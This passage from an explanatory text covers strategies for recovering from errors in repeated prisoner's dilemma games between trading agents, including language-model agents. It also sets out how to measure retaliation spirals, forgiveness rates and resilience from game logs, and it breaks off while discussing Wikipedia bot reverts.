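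Generosity cost the program nothing here. The generous version averaged 7.97 guilders a round, about the same as the strict version's 7.86. The two players' combined earnings rose from 15.58 to 16.77, so nearly all of the gain went to the participant. Van Lange and colleagues expect generosity to fail against people who want to come out ahead of their partner. They also cite simulations in which giving back slightly less than one receives works better when errors affect at least half of all rounds.

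Errors can also make players think less of each other. In *Promoting Cooperation and Trust in "Noisy" Situations* (Klapwijk and Van Lange, 2009), people delivered parcels through a virtual city for a partner that was again a program. The deliverer earned money for every second on the road and the sender lost more than twice as much, so delivering quickly was cooperative. Roadblocks sometimes delayed the partner by seven seconds.

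In their second study, 122 people made nine deliveries each. The partner matched the participant's last delivery time, or was four seconds faster or four seconds slower. Participants then rated their trust in the partner from 1 to 7. Three delays reduced average trust in the tit-for-tat partner from 4.17 to 3.18. Trust in the generous partner fell only from 4.30 to 4.22.

The effect on behaviour was weaker. Overall cooperation did not differ significantly between the generous and tit-for-tat partners. But when there were delays, cooperation rose during the game with the generous partner and not with the other two. Measuring only the first few deliveries would have missed this increase.

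Klapwijk and Van Lange also tested a partner that always delivered quickly, whatever the participant did. In that study of 204 people, participants treated this partner no worse than they treated one playing tit for tat, although earlier research had found that people often exploit unconditional cooperators. Each participant made only eight deliveries, which may have been too few for them to discover that slow ones went unpunished.

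## When does contrition work better than generosity, and when does it fail?

Generous tit for tat forgives some defections no matter who started the quarrel, so a persistent defector gains from it. Contrite tit for tat accepts a defection without retaliating only when its own mistake provoked it. If the first purchasing agent ships late and the second withholds valves in response, the first accepts this as fair and ships on time the next day. But it retaliates every time the second agent withholds valves for no reason.

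### Contrite tit for tat

The economist Robert Sugden proposed the rule in his 1986 book *The Economics of Rights, Cooperation and Welfare*. Axelrod described it in 2012 as a rule with three states:

- **Content:** the agent cooperates, and it stays content until one of the two players defects alone.
- **Provoked:** the agent was content and its partner defected alone. It now defects until the partner cooperates, and then becomes content again.
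- **Contrite:** the agent was content and defected alone by mistake. It now cooperates, and it becomes content again as soon as a cooperative move has gone through, even if the partner defected in that round.

The table follows two contrite agents, A and B, through both kinds of error. As before, A's move comes first. The table shows each agent's state at the start of the next round.

| Round | Execution error | States (A, B) | Misperception | States (A, B) |
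|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | D (meant as C), C | contrite, provoked | C (read as D), C | content, provoked |
| 4 | C, D | content, content | C, D | provoked, content |
| 5 | C, C | content, content | D, C | content, provoked |
| 6 | C, C | content, content | C, D | provoked, content |

After the execution error in round 3, B retaliates once, in round 4, and cooperation returns in round 5. Each agent earns 5 points over rounds 3 and 4 instead of 6. Plain tit for tat in A's place would have answered B's defection by defecting in round 5, but A is contrite when B defects, so it cooperates.

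B mistakes A's cooperation in round 3 for a defection. A has nothing to be contrite about, so it treats B's defection in round 4 as unprovoked and defects in round 5. B believes A defected first, so it sees this as a second unprovoked defection. The two agents then alternate defections, as they would under plain tit for tat.

When misperceptions are the only errors, contrite tit for tat plays exactly like tit for tat, because an agent that always makes the move it intended never becomes contrite. It takes the same average of about 150 rounds to recover at a 1% error rate and earns the same long-run average of 2.25 points. Two contrite agents average 2.98 points when execution errors are the only errors.

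Some theorists describe the rule in terms of "standing". Both players begin in good standing. A player loses it by defecting without justification and regains it by cooperating. A contrite agent defects only when it is in good standing and its partner is not. Boyd (1989), in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, showed that when players make mistakes, a modified tit for tat can be evolutionarily stable: once nearly everyone uses it, no rare alternative can spread. Unconditional defection is stable in the same sense, so stability alone doesn't explain how a population becomes cooperative. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *The Logic of Contrition*, found that contrite tit for tat is as good as tit for tat at invading populations of defectors, and copes much better with execution errors when it plays against itself. They also found it vulnerable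 to errors in perception, which can leave the two players disagreeing about each other's standing.

An agent's move can also go wrong without the agent noticing. Suppose the dispatch system reports the castings as sent, but the truck breaks down at the gate. The castings are late, as in an execution error, but the first agent doesn't know it, just as after a misperception. Contrition therefore fails here too. Au and Nau (2006), in *Accident or Intention*, give this as the reason contrition was less useful in a 2005 programming competition, where the organisers' software reversed moves without telling the program that made them.

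### Pavlov

Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its last move after a good result (5 or 3 points) and switches after a bad one (1 or 0), regardless of who is to blame. It therefore cooperates when both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, Nowak and Sigmund (1993) reported Pavlov's unexpected success in simulations where strategies mutated and competed.

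Two Pavlov agents recover from both kinds of error:

| Round | Execution error | Points (A, B) | Misperception | Points (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | D (meant as C), C | 5, 0 | C (read as D), C | 3, 3 |
| 4 | D, D | 1, 1 | C, D | 0, 5 |
| 5 | C, C | 3, 3 | D, D | 1, 1 |
| 6 | C, C | 3, 3 | C, C | 3, 3 |

After the execution error, A has earned 5 points and defects again, while B has earned nothing and switches to defection. Both then earn 1 point, so both switch to cooperation. A misperception takes one round longer to repair if B works out its payoff from the move it misread. If B checked its actual payoff instead, it would see 3 points and keep cooperating.

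In both cases the agent that made no mistake loses 5 points and the other loses nothing. With a 1% rate of either kind of error, two Pavlov agents average 2.95 points in the long run.

Pavlov does badly against a steady defector. It alternates between cooperating, which earns 0, and defecting, which earns 1, so it averages half a point a round. The defector averages 3, the same as it would get from steady mutual cooperation. Generous tit for tat would have to forgive half of all defections to do this badly.

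Pavlov also does poorly with a partner that plays tit for tat. If the Pavlov agent defects once by mistake, it defects again in the next round while its partner retaliates. It then cooperates while its partner retaliates a second time, so it switches back to defection just as its partner returns to cooperation, and the three rounds repeat. Until another error breaks the cycle, each agent averages 2 points per round, compared with 2.5 in an ordinary echo.

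Even between two Pavlov agents, recovery depends on both moving at the same time. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) studied players that take turns, as two agents exchanging offers would. When Pavlov agents take turns, one unnoticed error leaves the pair repeating two defections and one cooperative move until another error occurs. The study found that a rule called Forgiver did much better. It answers a defection with one defection, then cooperates on its next move whatever the partner has done in the meantime. Forgiver recovers in three rounds without having to detect its own mistakes.

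They compared the rules over 100 rounds with a 5% error rate, in a game where cooperating costs 1 point and gives the partner 3. Two Forgivers earned 174.8 points each, two Pavlov agents 106.5 and two tit-for-tat agents 104.5. But against a partner that always defected, Forgiver lost 36.1 points and the defector gained 148.4. Their formula for endless games implies that constant defectors cannot invade a population of Forgivers at this error rate if cooperating gives the partner more than about 2.3 times what it costs the cooperator.

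### Mixed company

Wu and Axelrod tested generous tit for tat, contrite tit for tat and Pavlov against the 63 rules from Axelrod's second tournament, with a 1% chance of error on each move. Generous tit for tat did best at first. They then ran an ecological simulation, in which successful rules make up a growing share of the population. Contrite tit for tat did best once the less successful rules had been displaced. Wu and Axelrod concluded that Pavlov was "not robust".

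The order makes sense because generosity can end a quarrel that either agent started, while contrition ends only those the contrite agent started. The people who wrote the 63 rules had no reason to expect errors, so few of their programs are likely to have made amends for one. When a plain tit-for-tat partner defects by mistake, the contrite agent is the injured party, so it retaliates, the partner copies the retaliation, and an echo begins.

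With execution errors at 1%, a contrite agent averages 2.54 points in the long run against a tit-for-tat partner, while a generous agent with g = 1/3 averages 2.92. Once most partners are contrite, each repairs its own mistakes, and the contrite agent averages 2.98. Two generous agents average almost as much against each other (2.97), so in a peaceful population contrition's main advantage is that a defector gains nothing by exploiting it.

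On this evidence, a firm would do better with generosity if it knows nothing about its partner's agent, and slightly better with contrition if it runs both agents or can agree on a rule with its partner. Wu and Axelrod define noise as errors in carrying out a choice, so their ranking is not evidence for contrition where misperceptions are common.

### Tit for tat with anti-tit for tat

Contrite tit for tat has to keep track of standing. Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, looked for a rule that needs only the moves of the last two rounds. There are 65,536 such rules, and the search kept those that met three conditions:

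- Two players who both use the rule return to cooperation after an execution error.
- No partner can repeatedly come out ahead of a player who uses it.
- The rule takes advantage of partners that always cooperate. Otherwise unconditional cooperators could slowly multiply, and defectors could then live off them.

Four rules passed, and they differed only in what they did after simultaneous mistakes. One of them also recovers from simultaneous mistakes. It plays tit for tat until it detects its own mistake, then switches to anti-tit for tat, which does the opposite of the partner's last move. It returns to tit for tat when both players cooperate again, or when the partner has defected alone twice in a row.

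Suppose A defects by mistake in round 3 while B cooperates. In round 4, A does the opposite of B's last move and defects again, while B retaliates for the mistake. In round 5, A does the opposite of B's defection and cooperates, while B retaliates for A's second defection. In round 6, A again does the opposite of B's last move and cooperates, and B copies A's cooperation from round 5. Both agents are cooperating again three rounds after the error, and each has lost 3 points. With contrite tit for tat, each would have lost 1 point.

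A needs the second defection because it remembers only two rounds. If A had cooperated in round 4, it would have remembered defecting and then cooperating, while B cooperated and then defected. The same two rounds can occur in an echo that B started, where A has to retaliate to avoid exploitation. By defecting twice, A produces a sequence that tit for tat never produces on its own. A can recognise the sequence as its own repair, and B cannot trigger it.

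The rule works badly for very forgiving partners. If the partner always cooperates, A sees no defection to reverse after its mistake and keeps defecting. This lasts until either side makes another error, which takes about 50 rounds on average at a 1% error rate. Yi and colleagues attribute this to the third condition. For a supplier whose agent never retaliates, it would mean about ten weeks of late deliveries after a single fault.

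This rule fails under misperception for the same reason contrition does. An agent that has made no mistake of its own keeps playing tit for tat, so a misread move starts an ordinary echo. If execution errors also occur, the next one ends the echo, after about 50 rounds at a 1% error rate. Yi and colleagues therefore expect the rule to withstand misperceptions only if misperceptions are rare enough for the pair to recover between them.

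The rule was also tested in a simulated population alongside the 16 deterministic rules that remember one round. It took over almost the entire population in 99.3% of runs from 4,854 different starting mixtures. Contrite tit for tat was not included, so the simulation doesn't show which of the two would win.

### Symbolic noise detection

Au and Nau illustrate a different approach with a British officer's story from the First World War. British and German soldiers were standing on their own parapets when a salvo of shells arrived. A German soldier climbed back up and shouted an apology, blaming the Prussian artillery. Au and Nau argue that the British could believe him because the apology fitted the German infantry's earlier behaviour.

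The Derived Belief Strategy is a program that checks a partner's odd move against the partner's past behaviour. It models the partner with four rules, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Each rule gives the chance that the partner will cooperate next. The model starts as tit for tat. Once the partner has reacted to an outcome in the same way several times in a row, the program treats that reaction as fixed.

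Suppose the partner then defects after a round of mutual cooperation, which it has never done before. The program counts the violation but keeps its model of the partner unchanged, and it chooses its next move by searching ahead for the best result against that model. If the partner behaves normally the next time the same situation arises, the program resets the count to zero. If the count passes a limit, the program treats the partner as having changed and begins to revise its model.

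The most successful version used a limit of four. The limit had to be fairly high because the 2005 competition reversed 10% of all moves. In a 200-round game, there is an 84% chance of errors in two consecutive rounds at some point, and a 16% chance of errors in three consecutive rounds.

The competition had 165 entries, nine of them versions of this program. Seven of the nine finished in the top ten, and the best came third with an average of 408.0 points a game, or 2.04 a round. Tit for two tats came 30th with 388.4 and tit for tat 33rd with 388.2. The programs that came first and second each led a team of twenty, in which the other nineteen gave up points to raise the leader's score. *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (2006), Au and Nau's longer account, reports that their program would have won if the organisers had kept these teams small.

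The 5% gain over tit for tat came even though about a third of the field belonged to such teams, whose members mostly defected against outsiders. Against the other 105 programs, Au and Nau's best entry achieved mutual cooperation in 54% of rounds, compared with 33% for tit for tat. Tit for two tats reached 55%, but its partners defected while it cooperated in 20% of rounds, compared with 15% for Au and Nau's program.

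Waiting to see whether a defection is repeated seems to do little harm even when there are no errors. Knight and colleagues included a version of this strategy in an error-free tournament with 272 entries, and it came 15th.

The method can work even if the agent doesn't know it has made a mistake. If the agent unknowingly defects and a tit-for-tat partner retaliates, the agent sees the retaliation as an odd move and ignores it, so no cycle of retaliation starts. The same reasoning should apply to misperceptions, although the competition didn't include any.

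The method can still be exploited by what Au and Nau call a "hypocrite", a partner that mostly plays tit for tat but occasionally defects on purpose. If the partner did this in one round out of ten without retaliation, it would average 3.2 points and the agent would average 2.7. The method also needs partners that behave consistently. It would have few fixed rules to work with if the partner were a language model that reacts differently to the same situation from one day to the next.

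### Choosing a rule for trading agents

The table shows the average number of rounds before cooperation returns when both agents use the same rule, assuming a 1% error rate with all errors of the kind named. The last column gives the average points per round earned by a partner that always defects. Steady cooperation would earn it 3.

| Rule | Recovery from an execution error | Recovery from a misperception | Constant defector's points |
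|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | about 150 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| Generous tit for tat, g = 1/3 | 3 | 3 | 2.33 |
| Contrite tit for tat | 2 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| Pavlov | 2 | 3 | 3.00 |
| Tit for tat with anti-tit for tat | 3 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| Symbolic noise detection | 1, once it knows the partner's habits | 1, once it knows the partner's habits | close to 1 after a short delay |

Contrition works quickly and gives a defector nothing extra, but it needs a record that both sides accept, and trading firms usually keep separate logs. If both agents can read the carrier's time-stamped delivery scans, the second agent can check whether the castings came late before it holds back any valves, so a misperception does no harm. The first agent can also learn about the truck that broke down at the gate. An apology from a language-model agent could pass on the same information if the partner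 believes it.

The record also has to be in a language-model agent's prompt when the agent chooses its next move. If the prompt lists the orders the agent gave rather than the goods that arrived, the agent cannot recognise that its own delivery was late and has no reason to accept the punishment.

Where no shared record exists, a designer can combine contrition and generosity by letting a provoked agent forgive with a small probability g. The pair then recovers from a visible execution error within two rounds and from a misperception in 1/g rounds on average. With g = 0.1, recovery from a misperception takes an average of ten rounds instead of about 150, but a constant defector's average score rises from 1.00 to 1.40 points.

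## How are spiral length, recovery time and forgiveness computed from a log?

The recovery times in the last table follow from rules that somebody wrote down in advance. A researcher studying language-model agents has only a log of their moves, and must work out from it where each quarrel began, how long it lasted and which agent ended it. Suppose the log covers sixteen rounds between purchasing agents A and B:

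| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | C | C | C | D | C | D | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| **B** | C | C | C | C | D | C | D | C | C | C | D | C | C | C | C | C |

The agents cooperated in 27 of their 32 moves, or 84%. With the usual payoffs, A earned 43 points and B earned 48, for a total of 91, compared with 96 under steady cooperation.

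### Spiral length and recovery time

Call a round peaceful if both agents cooperate in it. In the simplest version of the count:

- A provocation is a defection that comes straight after a peaceful round.
- A later defection is retaliatory if the partner defected in the round before it.
- Recovery comes in the first peaceful round after the provocation.

Spiral length is the number of retaliatory defections between provocation and recovery. Recovery time is the number of rounds from one to the other.

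A's defection in round 4 is the first provocation. Each defection in rounds 5, 6 and 7 is a response to the one before, and both agents cooperate again in round 8, so the spiral length is 3 and the recovery time is 4. B's defection in round 11 is the second provocation. Both agents cooperate in round 12, so the spiral length is 0 and the recovery time is 1.

The second case belongs in the mean even though nobody retaliated. Dropping cases like it would raise the mean length from 1.5 to 3 and remove agents that always forgive at once from the data.

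One peaceful round is a weak test of peace. Suppose B defects every other round and A never retaliates. The simple count then gives an endless series of provocations, each with a recovery time of 1, although B is exploiting A the whole time. If recovery needs two peaceful rounds in a row, the same log contains a single spiral that never ends. The analyst therefore has to choose how many peaceful rounds must come before a provocation and how many must follow before recovery counts. For the sixteen-round log, the choice has these effects:

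| Peaceful rounds needed before | Peaceful rounds needed after | Spirals | Length | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 and 0 | 4 and 1 |
| 1 to 3 | 4 or 5 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 to 3 | 6 or more | 1, unfinished | 3 so far | unknown |
| 4 or more | any number | none | – | – |

Recovery time here ends at the first round of the confirmed peace. Counting to the last round would add the waiting period to every spiral's recovery time.

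The number of cooperative rounds required before a spiral should be no larger than the number required after it. Otherwise some defections come too late to belong to the old spiral and too early to start a new one. Both numbers should also suit the error rate. If two agents always mean to cooperate and each errs 1% of the time, they have a 90% chance of getting through five rounds without an error. The chance is only 26% if each errs in one move out of eight, the rate Fudenberg and colleagues used in their main treatments. At that rate, a five-round requirement would merge many separate quarrels. No value is right for every log, so it makes sense to report results for two or three values.

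Time can be measured in rounds or in days. If round 1 fell on a Monday and the agents trade on working days, the first spiral ran from Thursday to the following Wednesday, which is four rounds but six days. Rounds are better for comparing agents that trade at different speeds, and days are better for estimating what a quarrel cost. An agent can retaliate by delaying the next deal, which adds days but no rounds, so a study of real trade needs both measures.

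### What counts as a defection

A move can have three versions: what the agent intended, what took effect and what the partner saw. Recovery time is computed from the moves that took effect, and forgiveness from how an agent meant to respond to a defection it saw. Fudenberg and colleagues could separate intention from outcome because their software stored both. If a log held only outcomes, a tit-for-tat player whose moves flip one time in eight would appear to forgive 12.5% of defections, although it never meant to forgive any.

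The software that runs a game can record defections that the agents may not have chosen. In the test games of *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), the program enters a defection when it cannot read a model's answer after one retry. Unless the log marks these moves, an analyst could mistake a badly formatted reply for a provocation.

### Forgiveness, leniency and return

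The forgiveness rate is the share of a partner's defections that an agent answers with cooperation in the next round. The log contains five defections to answer:

| Defection | Answer in the next round | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| A, round 4 | B defects | Leniency: no |
| B, round 5 | A defects | Return: no |
| A, round 6 | B defects | Return: no |
| B, round 7 | A cooperates | Return: yes |
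| B, round 11 | A cooperates | Leniency: yes |

The overall forgiveness rate is 2/5, which combines a leniency rate of 1/2 and a return rate of 1/3. A forgave two of the three defections it faced, and B forgave neither of its two. A defection in round 16 would not have counted, because the log ends before the other agent could respond.

These samples are tiny. An agent that forgives a third of all defections at random would still score 0/2 in 44% of cases, so B may be no stricter than a generous tit-for-tat player. The overall rate also depends on the averaging method. Pooling all five defections gives 2/5, while averaging the two agents' rates gives 1/3, because pooling gives more weight to A, which had more defections to answer.

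In this log, the overall forgiveness rate and the mean spiral length can be calculated from each other. During an echo, each defection gets one response, which either ends the spiral or makes it one longer. Two spirals with three retaliations between them give a forgiveness rate of 2/(2 + 3), or 2/5, and a mean length of 1/(2/5) − 1, or 1.5. This is the same formula as for generous tit for tat, but here it follows from counting alone. It stops working once both agents defect in the same round. It also doesn't measure how much the lengths vary, and neither spiral's length was close to 1.5.

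Leniency and return rate can differ completely. The Forgiver rule of Zagorsky and colleagues always retaliates once and then always makes peace, so its leniency is 0% and its return rate is 100%. Against a constant defector, tit for two tats does the opposite, forgiving the first defection but none of the later ones.

Published figures need checking against their definitions. By Fudenberg and colleagues' measures, forgiveness in the same log is 4/4 and leniency is 0/1, because leniency counts only the first defection of the game. The four forgiveness cases don't count toward the return rate of 1/3, because the partner had cooperated in the round before each one.

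### Three logs with the same average

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, a set of tests for language-model agents, object to judging agents by average scores, because very different strategies can produce the same score. The sixteen-round log has two close relatives that make the point:

| A defects in rounds | B defects in rounds | Spirals | Lengths | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 6 | 5, 7, 11 | 2 | 3, 0 | 2/5 |
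| 3, 9 | 6, 12, 15 | 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5/5 |
| 13, 15 | 12, 14, 16 | 1, unfinished | at least 4 | 0/4 |

In all three pairs, the agents cooperate 84% of the time, A earns 43 points and B earns 48. The second pair has a series of small accidents and forgives each one. The third pair cooperates fully for eleven rounds, then enters an echo that may last months. These totals don't distinguish the pairs, but the difference matters to anyone deciding whether to leave the agents unsupervised for another week.

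### The four conditional probabilities

A memory-one strategy chooses its move by looking only at the last round. Four probabilities describe it completely, one for each combination of its own last move and its partner's. Santa-Barbara (1971), in *Modes of Conflict Resolution and Stable Outcomes*, a psychology thesis on two-person games, gave each a name:

| Last round (own move, partner's move) | Name | Tit for tat | Generous tit for tat | Pavlov | Agent A | Agent B |
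|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | Trustworthiness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9/10 | 9/10 |
| C, D | Forgiveness | 0 | g | 0 | 2/3 | 0/2 |
| D, C | Repentance | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/2 | 3/3 |
| D, D | Trust | 0 | g | 1 | no cases | no cases |

Santa-Barbara's "forgiveness" is narrower than the forgiveness rate, which covers every defection by the partner and therefore mixes the second row with the fourth:

forgiveness rate = (n₁ × P(C after C, D) + n₂ × P(C after D, D)) / (n₁ + n₂),

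where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of times the agent faced each situation. In the sixteen-round log n₂ is zero, so the two measures agree. *CoopEval* (2026) sorts language models' moves by the other player's last move alone, which merges these rows.

Repentance is the closest measure to contrition, but it can't identify contrition on its own. It distinguishes a contrite agent from one like Pavlov, which defects again after an unpunished defection, but plain tit for tat and contrite tit for tat both have perfect repentance scores. These two rules differ one round later, when the partner retaliates and the contrite agent accepts it. That decision is counted in the C, D row, along with the agent's responses to unprovoked attacks.

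To measure contrition, the analyst has to look back two rounds and split that row. B's defections in rounds 5 and 7 punished A's earlier defections. A defected again after the first punishment and cooperated after the second, so its contrition is 1/2. B's defection in round 11 was unprovoked, so A's cooperation afterwards counts as leniency. B's contrition can't be measured because A never punished B's one unprovoked defection.

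A model can look conciliatory on some of the four numbers but not on others. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) estimated them from games between language models. OpenAI's model cooperated 99.6% of the time after mutual cooperation and 47.3% of the time after its partner had exploited it, but only 32.3% of the time after it had exploited a cooperating partner. The paper describes that last rate as very forgiving, though tit for tat would always cooperate in that situation. Another model in the contest cooperated 62.6% of the time after being exploited and 64.7% of the time after exploiting its partner.

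Jung and colleagues use the difference between the first two rows to measure how strongly an agent reacts to betrayal. The difference is 0.23 for A and 0.90 for B. A value near zero is ambiguous, because an agent that always cooperates and one that always defects both score zero.

Four numbers are enough only if the agent ignores everything before the last round. During an echo, a memory-one agent must have the same rates of return and leniency, because in both cases it has just cooperated and its partner has just defected. A clear gap between the two rates is therefore a sign of longer memory. Fudenberg and colleagues used a regression to test whether the partner's move two rounds earlier helped predict a player's next move. It did in the games with errors, but they detected no such effect in the games without errors. They had to control for how cooperative each player was in general, since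 a mixture of different memory-one players can look like one player with a long memory.

Another approach is to match a log against a list of known strategies. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained classifiers on simulated games by unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors, tit for tat and Pavlov, with and without a 5% error rate. They applied the best classifier to ten-round games between language models. Such a classifier can return only strategies on its list. When Fudenberg and colleagues checked their own matching method on simulated players, it misidentified generous tit for tat as tit for three tats until they added random strategies to the list. If a log contains no defections, tit for tat, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation fit it equally well.

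### The cooperative resilience score

A researcher can plot how well a group is doing over time, instead of counting moves, and compare the curve with one from an undisturbed run. *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues, 2024) builds a score this way. The agents harvest apples that grow back only if the agents leave some on the tree, and the researchers disturb the group by removing apples or sending in greedy bots.

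The failure profile F covers the decline, from the disturbance to the group's worst moment. It is the area under the disturbed curve divided by the area under the undisturbed one. The recovery profile G is the same ratio from the worst moment to the end of the recovery period. A time-weighted average joins them:

J = (t + F × d + G × r) / (t + d + r),

where t is the time before the disturbance, d the length of the decline and r the length of the recovery period. A score of 1 means that the group did as well as it would have done undisturbed.

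The researchers calculate J separately for several indicators, such as the number of apples left and how equally the agents share them, then combine them with a harmonic mean. A single bad result lowers a harmonic mean more than an ordinary average. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have a harmonic mean of 0.60 but an ordinary average of 0.75.

The first spiral in the sixteen-round log can serve as an example. The only indicator is the pair's joint points, and the baseline is 6 points a round. Over rounds 1 to 10, t is 3. The pair drops to 5 points at once, so d is 1 and F is 5/6. In the next six rounds it earns 33 points against a baseline of 36, so G is 11/12. J is then 0.93.

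When the baseline is level, as it is here, the formula reduces to average performance relative to the baseline, so the division into failure and recovery makes no difference. If the analyst treats everything after the first defection as one disturbance, all three logs with 84% cooperation score 91/96, or 0.95. The method is more useful when the undisturbed curve rises or falls, as with a stock of apples.

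Another difficulty is that a pair with two quarrels can get the same score as a pair with none. To reward groups that learn, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues average the scores for two successive disturbances and multiply the result by 1 plus the improvement. The first spiral scores 0.93 and the second, measured over rounds 8 to 16, scores 0.98. The combined score is slightly more than 1, which the method cuts to 1. Similarly, in the apple experiments, one group of trained agents scored higher after three mild disturbances than after two, which the researchers put down to the reward for improvement.

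*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) used the score to compare people with agents built on GPT-4. Both played the apple game alongside a bot that overharvested throughout, in nine scenarios with one to three sudden losses of apples. Only some groups could exchange messages. The human groups scored higher than the GPT-4 groups, and messages changed the human groups' scores only modestly. Without messages, the GPT-4 groups scored much lower as the losses grew. Messages raised their scores in every scenario, but not to the human level.

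That comparison needed a shared baseline because a group that always does badly can look perfectly resilient when measured against its own undisturbed behaviour. Two agents that always defect, for example, lose nothing when provoked. The researchers therefore used the median of all four groups' typical curves as the baseline. The result concerns one older model in one shared-resource game, and it doesn't show whether the agents bore grudges. The GPT-4 groups tended to eat the last apples, which can ruin a harvest without any retaliation.

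*Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026) uses the score to rank recorded games and train new agents toward the higher-ranked ones. The formulas printed in that paper and in the 2025 comparison define F and G as running totals of the ratio, then multiply them by time again. Applied as printed, they would give an undisturbed run a score of 2.8 instead of 1 if t, d and r were 3, 4 and 3 rounds. Anyone computing the score from a log should use the 2024 version.

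### Endings that repair nothing

Retaliation can stop, or settle into a fixed pattern, without any return to mutual cooperation. The table shows four ways a spiral between A and B can end:

| Ending | Later rounds (A, B) | Pair's points per round | New retaliations | A's forgiveness rate from then on | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | C, C | 6 | none | no cases | finite |
| A submits | C, D | 5, all to B | none | 100% | none |
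| Permanent grudge | D, D | 2 | two per round | 0% | none |
| Exit | no more rounds | none | none | no cases | none |

Submission scores well on almost every measure except recovery time, because A forgives everything, nobody retaliates and the pair still earns five sixths of the full-cooperation payoff. An equality indicator would detect this, because A gets nothing, and the harmonic mean would then pull the resilience score toward zero. Santa-Barbara's results also suggest that a high forgiveness rate does not guarantee peace. The pairs that reached a high level of cooperation combined cooperative signals with firm retaliation, and the pairs that ended in conflict had often lacked that firmness.

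Comparing spiral length with recovery time helps distinguish these cases. In a pure echo, the length is one less than the recovery time. In mutual defection, the length grows by two each round, so it approaches twice the time elapsed. If the length stays far below the time elapsed, one agent has probably been tolerating the other's defections.

Exit is easy to miss because many logs record only completed deals. In the model in *The Condition for Generous Trust*, one party can decline to trust the other in any round, and both then receive a fixed "isolation" payoff. A trading log would need to record such refusals. Exit also differs from a censored spiral, one still under way when observation stops, because no recovery would follow an exit however long observation continued.

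### Separating the agent from its partner

A spiral is a property of a pair of agents. A strict tit-for-tat agent, for example, recovers far sooner with a generous partner than with another strict tit-for-tat agent.

The forgiveness rate depends on the partner too. For example, an agent might cooperate with probability 0.6 after C, D and 0.1 after D, D. If its partner defects only occasionally, during peace, the agent forgives 60% of defections. If its partner always defects, the agent spends most rounds in mutual defection and forgives only 20%. The four separate probabilities are the same with both partners, so they describe the agent itself better, provided that it responds only to the previous round.

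One way to isolate an agent's behavior is to give every agent the same scripted partners. Jung and colleagues use two generous programs and two extortionate ones, with 50 games of 30 rounds against each. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* has each model play four fixed programs and then a copy of itself. The games between copies show how two such agents interact, but they can't separate the agent's part in a conflict from its partner's, because changing one always changes the other.

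A round-robin tournament varies each agent's partners. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), language models write strategies, software turns these into programs, and every program plays every other for 1,000 rounds. In some matches, each move has a 10% chance of being flipped. A tournament with ten agents has 45 pairings. A researcher can then estimate how each agent does across all partners, how each partner affects all agents, and what remaining effect is specific to each pair.

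A model that adds an effect for each agent can leave a remainder too large to ignore. With a 1% error rate and g = 1/3, recovery takes about 150 rounds for two strict agents, about 5.5 for a mixed pair and 3 for two generous ones. The additive model would predict about minus 32 rounds for the generous pair. Reports should therefore give recovery times for each pair, with averages for single agents only as a supplement.

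The analysis also has to account for the pairing, because the sixteen rounds of one quarrel are not independent observations. Fudenberg and colleagues allowed for this by clustering their standard errors on both the player and the pair. When each agent has only a few defections to respond to, a multilevel model can help by estimating every agent's probabilities together with the variation between agents, which pulls an estimate like B's 0/2 toward the average. *Greater effects of mutual cooperation and defection on subsequent cooperation* applied such models to the four probabilities in human players.

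The calculation needs a further change when an agent has several partners at once, because there is no single "partner's last move". *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) instead uses the level of cooperation among the agent's neighbours, divided into bands. It estimates the chance of cooperation in each band separately for agents that had just cooperated and agents that had just defected.

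## How can retaliation be told apart from routine or coincidental clashes?

The counting rule in the last section treats a defection as retaliatory if the partner defected in the round before, so it uses only the order of the moves. Suppose a storm closes the roads near the first firm on Tuesday and near the second firm on Wednesday. The castings arrive late, then the valves do, and the rule counts the late valves as retaliation, although neither agent was responding to the other. Or suppose the second firm makes its valves from the first firm's castings. Late castings then cause late valves whenever stock runs out, even if the second agent never retaliates.

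Researchers have debated this problem most thoroughly for Wikipedia's editing bots. Two teams studied the same kind of record and disagreed about whether the bots were fighting.

### Counting reverts

A Wikipedia bot is a program that makes repetitive edits, such as repairing links, from its own account. A revert is an edit that undoes someone else's work by restoring an earlier version of a page. In *Even good bots fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) traced reverts in 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. They computed a digital fingerprint of an article's full text after every edit, and a repeated fingerprint meant that the article had returned to an earlier state.

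A raw count of hostile acts is hard to interpret without the number of opportunities for them. Over a decade, bots on English Wikipedia reverted other bots an average of 105 times each, while human editors reverted one another an average of 3 times. But bots make far more edits than people do, and a smaller share of those edits are reverts. Bots on Portuguese Wikipedia averaged 185 reverts of other bots and those on German Wikipedia only 24, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how much more the Portuguese bots edited.

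The researchers also followed each pair of editors over time with three measures:

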